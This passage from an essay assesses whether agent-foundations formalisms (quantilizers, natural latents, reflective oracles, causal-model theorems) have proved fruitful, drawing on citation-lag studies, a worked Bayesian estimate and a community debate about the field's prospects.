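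Kusum also proved that Solomonoff's method with a reflective oracle can learn an incomplete hypothesis that gives only lower and upper limits for a probability. Its forecasts eventually stay within those limits, or arbitrarily close to them, whatever process fills in the rest. This makes the method a rival to infra-Bayesianism for prediction, but not for choosing actions.

### Quantilizers

An agent that picks the action with the highest score will find any flaw in the scoring. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, another of the developers of logical induction, proposed the *quantilizer* as a milder alternative. It takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If an action drawn from that distribution has a one-in-a-million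 chance of being disastrous and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, however badly the score misjudges the disastrous actions.

The same bound appears in machine learning. Engineers often have a language model write n answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest, which makes any given bad answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single answer. But the procedure is simple and natural and needs no theory of quantilizers, and the bound takes one line to prove.

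Quantilizers are even closer to *expected shortfall*, a measure of risk that banks use, which is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. Mathematicians showed around 2000 that this equals the greatest average loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer uses the distribution that gives this maximum, but for gains instead of losses. This recurrence suggests that limiting departures from a known distribution is a sound idea, though financial mathematicians had already worked out most of the theory.

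### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *natural latents* concern whether two minds that predict the world equally well must have the same concepts. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A variable is a natural latent for them if

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the variable;
- one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin is approximately a natural latent for two batches of 1,000 tosses. The batches are independent given the bias, and either one is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

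A short argument shows why different minds should agree on such a variable. Let L be a natural latent, and let M be any other variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Given M, we can still calculate L from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. But X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so L must be independent of itself, which is possible only if its value is fixed. Anyone who knows M therefore knows L. If M is also a natural latent, the reverse holds too, so each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved versions that still work when the two conditions hold only approximately, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

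Levine cites natural latents as a first answer to whose variables a model recovered from an agent's behaviour would use, which is the purpose Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. Information theorists had studied each of the two conditions in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the information that can be recovered from either of two sources alone, and Aaron Wyner measured how much one must know to make the sources independent. The exact version of the concept therefore has a history outside agent foundations, which counts in favour of the concept but gives Wentworth and Lorell less of the credit.

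### Imported formalisms

Some formalisms popular in agent foundations came from other fields, and their successes are evidence about those fields. Causal models are the clearest case. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about whether a capable agent must have a model of its world. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients who carry a certain gene and 30% of the rest, while treatment B cures 60% of all patients. If an experimenter sets the share of carriers to α, A is better when 0.3 + 0.6α exceeds 0.6, which happens when α is above 0.5. An agent that switches from B to A at exactly 0.5 behaves as if it knew these cure rates, while one that switches at 0.25 behaves as if B cured only 45%.

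Richens and Everitt proved that repeating this trick recovers a causal model from the behaviour of almost any agent that does well under enough such interventions. The model becomes exact as the agent's mistakes disappear. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its score. They later proved a theorem with David Abel about agents that pursue long chains of goals. For a chain of n goals, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Agent foundations researchers had long asked whether agents need such models, but the definition of an intervention and the theorems about graphs came from Pearl's work on causal inference.

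Solomonoff induction is half a century older than agent foundations. In 2025 Peter Bloem trained a model on the output of random computations, roughly the kind of data Solomonoff's theory assumes, before showing it any real data. The model could already predict patterns in several kinds of real data, and it learned faster and generalised better when he then trained it on that data. This is a practical test of Solomonoff's original idea, so it counts little towards the fruitfulness of agent foundations.

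The last import is *singular learning theory*, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Akaike's score penalizes a model for every adjustable parameter, but the effects of parameters can overlap. In the model y = abx, only the product of a and b matters, so the penalty should be about the same as for a model with one parameter. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out the right penalty for such models, including neural networks. AI safety researchers now estimate the same quantity during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes. Their use of the theory is new, but Watanabe had neural networks in mind from early on.

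## How long to wait before judging a formalism

Most formalisms in agent foundations are about a decade old, and few people outside the field use them. A defender can reply that some mathematics existed for much longer before its most famous use.

| Mathematics | Date | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conic sections | About 350 BC | Kepler's elliptical orbits, 1609 | About 1,950 years |
| Euler's theorem on remainders | 1763 | Public-key cryptography (RSA), 1977 | 214 years |
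| Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 years |
| Radon's transform | 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years |

Some of these lags are less impressive than they look. Greek mathematicians used parabolas to design mirrors that focus sunlight, so conic sections had a practical use long before Kepler. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1854 that physical forces might determine the geometry of space, so general relativity was close to an application he had hoped for.

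In 1917, Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a quantity that varies across a flat region from its totals along all the straight lines through it. A CT scanner has to solve the same problem, because each X-ray beam measures only the total density along its path. But Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, worked out the mathematics independently and learned of Radon's paper only later. The 54 years between that paper and the first CT scan of a patient in 1971 are therefore how long it took people to need the result, which is different from how long the paper took to help them.

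Euler's theorem did help. It implies that if a number shares no factor with 33, its 20th power leaves remainder 1 on division by 33. Someone can therefore publish 33 and 3 and keep 7 secret, because 3 × 7 is one more than 20. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, which leaves remainder 31. The owner of the secret number raises 31 to the 7th power, which leaves remainder 4, the original message. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret number by finding their factors.

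### Measured lags

Famous cases are poor evidence of how often a formalism finds a use after a long wait, because people retell them for the long wait and the good ending. They are less likely to retell cases where a formalism found a use after three years or never found one. Shannon's entropy, for instance, found a use in gambling after eight years and in dynamical systems after ten.

Scientists sometimes told Anthony van Raan, who evaluated research at Leiden University, that their neglected papers were ahead of their time. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) measured how often such papers are later cited more often. Of about a million articles published in 1988, only 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 over the next four years. The longer an article was neglected, the less likely it was to gain attention later. Articles that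 received twice as many citations after the period of neglect were about a hundred times rarer.

The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered the paper, probably because Romans had written it at the same institute. Without that colleague, the paper might have gone uncited for longer.

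Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition without fixed cut-offs. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then added up how far the actual citations fell below the line, giving more weight to years with few citations. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year or so scores about 100, while one whose citations rise steadily scores 0.

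"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" examined 22 million papers, found no boundary between sleepers and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. This conflicts with van Raan less than it seems to, because he also found a continuous range, and most of the 22 million papers had low scores for delayed recognition. Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced the most extreme sleepers. For about 80% of the top thousand sleepers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

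Citations are an imperfect record of use, however. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis "awoke" in 2002 by this measure, but statisticians had been using the method for decades. Burrell also pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* (2005) that if citations arrive at random, some papers will wake up by chance. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because when Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 with its real citations.

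In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between papers and patents in citations rather than years. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a patent through such a chain. Mathematics is among the fields farthest from patents, which seldom cite its papers directly, but it has many indirect links. These links are weak evidence of usefulness because any citation in the chain may be a courtesy, and a few steps can reach many works. If ten later papers cited every paper, four steps could reach 10,000 works.

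Both large studies also leave out papers that nobody cited. Ke and colleagues started with about 35 million papers and dropped nearly 13 million for that reason, though some of these were too recent to have had much chance of being cited.

### What silence shows

We can estimate how much a lack of outside uses should count against a formalism. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 30% of formalisms are fruitful beyond their original purpose, and that half of these show it within 20 years, half of the rest in the next 20, and so on. Of 1,000 formalisms, 300 are then fruitful, and about 212 of those will have no outside uses after ten years. Neither will the 700 that are not fruitful. The chance that a formalism with no outside uses after ten years is fruitful is therefore 212/912, or about 23%, down from 30%.

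| Years without an outside use | Chance that the formalism is fruitful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

Ten years without a successful outside use are thus weak evidence against a formalism. Time matters only because it lets people attempt such uses. Suppose the typical formalism in this example gets one serious attempt at an outside use per year, so that the left-hand column also counts failed attempts. A formalism tried only twice in ten years would still have a 29% chance of being fruitful, while one tried a hundred times would have about 1%.

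The result depends heavily on how often attempts succeed. The figures above imply that about one in 29 serious attempts to use a fruitful formalism succeeds. If the rate were one in five, ten failures would cut the chance that a formalism is fruitful from 30% to about 4%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely differs between formalisms.

A lack of attempts to use a formalism can also count against it, but only if experts looked at it and saw nothing they could use, rather than never having heard of it.

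### Work on an idea before it has proved itself

Even a good estimate of a formalism's fruitfulness doesn't settle whether to keep working on it. Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, since one can reasonably develop a theory, test it and try it on new problems without believing it. He proposed deciding whether to pursue a theory by its recent rate of progress in solving problems.

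In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) object that a theory may progress slowly because few people are working on it. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. By Laudan's measure, it wasn't worth pursuing during those years.

General relativity is a limited guide for agent foundations because physicists had strong reasons to accept it even while they neglected it. By 1925 it had already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit and predicted how much the sun bends starlight.

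Duerr and Fischer propose weighing the expected benefits of pursuing an idea against the resources it requires, as the philosopher Charles Peirce had suggested. The benefits are the virtues the idea might turn out to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and fertility. The resources are mainly researchers' time and effort, and simple, familiar ideas require less of them. Some projects are very likely to be worthwhile whatever the result. For example, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to teach them a great deal whether or not it found the Higgs boson. An idea can also be worth pursuing for its by-products, as some deliberately false models are.

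On this view, a fall from 30% to 23% seldom matters, since it reduces the expected benefit by less than a quarter. If the work was clearly worth doing before, it probably still is. The account is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because Duerr and Fischer offer no common scale for benefits and costs and allow competent people to weigh them differently. Agent foundations also lacks the collider's guarantee, because failing to find a good definition of agency would not show that there isn't one.

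### The dispute over agent foundations

The main agenda of agent foundations dates from 2014. By the made-up figures, a formalism with no outside use in the twelve years since would have a 22% chance of being fruitful. Reflective oracles have had an outside use, but some of the field's other formalisms have been tried elsewhere too rarely to judge. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, planned for about 35 people at the field's 2026 conference.

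Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* argues that the field lacks understanding, not data. It compares the field to the theory of computation, which people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without knowing anything about transistors. An anonymous critic replied in the comments that this comparison assumes what it needs to show, because computation turned out to have a neat formal theory but many intuitive ideas do not. The critic also thought people are too impressed by mathematics that found a use later, because they never hear about the far larger amount that didn't.

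The commenter aysja replied that experiments have the same problem, since most are forgotten too. Base rates also ignore how valuable the successes are, and aysja credited reasoning from first principles with Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory, among others. The critic responded that those ideas lasted because people later tested them, and that someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover a mistake.

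The critic is right that theories need testing, but testing matters mostly for deciding whether to accept a theory. Whether to pursue one depends more on whether it could eventually be tested. Altair replied that "experiments" was not meant to cover all contact with reality, and that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, though, Altair had no theory developed enough to test, and expected to need perhaps a few more years.

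That is a reasonable answer for now, but it could excuse any amount of delay. It would be more convincing if researchers said in advance which results they expected and by when, and what they would conclude if those results didn't come. The critic also raised the question of how far the AI systems people want to align really behave like agents, which data could help answer now and a mathematical definition can't answer alone.

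Other commenters disagreed about which field to compare it with. Nate Showell chose string theory, which also studies conditions that nobody can currently test. Mateusz Bagiński thought agents might resemble the subjects of complex systems research, where people can prove some things but must simulate or observe the rest. The critic had quoted an earlier argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that human behaviour is unlike planetary motion and calls for more experiment and less elegant theory. Ngo then joined the discussion to say they no longer held this view and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

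Altair had also claimed that Turing developed computability theory to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic posed by Hilbert. If so, Turing's work is a better example of unplanned fruitfulness than Altair realised, but it gives less support to a field that sets out to find the theory it will need.

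Cole Wyeth reported having expected language models to be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without any special training, and they apparently are. This counters the complaint that nothing in agent foundations connects to existing AI. But the theory behind the prediction was Solomonoff's, which the field only imported, and Wyeth called the prediction's connection to it very loose.

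### Waiting when time is short

The researchers want their theories in time to make powerful AI safe, and many of them expect such AI soon. In the example, a formalism that has not proved fruitful in twelve years has only about a 3.5% chance of doing so in the next five, though it has a 22% chance of doing so eventually. Waiting may be the right way to find out whether the formalism is any good, but it may not help the researchers decide what to do in the meantime.

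MIRI, which wrote the 2014 agenda, has mostly stopped waiting for results. MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and that it now focuses on informing policymakers and the public. Its reason was that alignment research in general had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

That judgement is about speed, not about whether the formalisms were sound. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) reports that MIRI closed its agent foundations team as part of the change. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, giving a personal opinion, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

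Altair largely accepts the argument from short timelines. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining the field, but continues to work on theory because of a personal advantage in it. Slowing AI down would also give theorists more time, and a regulator who demanded strong safety guarantees would need some theory to judge those guarantees.

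More attempts would also help. If people made ten times as many serious attempts per year, the 3.5% chance in the example would rise to about 18%. AI may make this possible. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which models conflicts between a person's present and future selves, developed its mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". With that many attempts, a few more years without a success would be much stronger evidence against a formalism than the last twelve have been, provided the attempts are serious and somebody records the failures.
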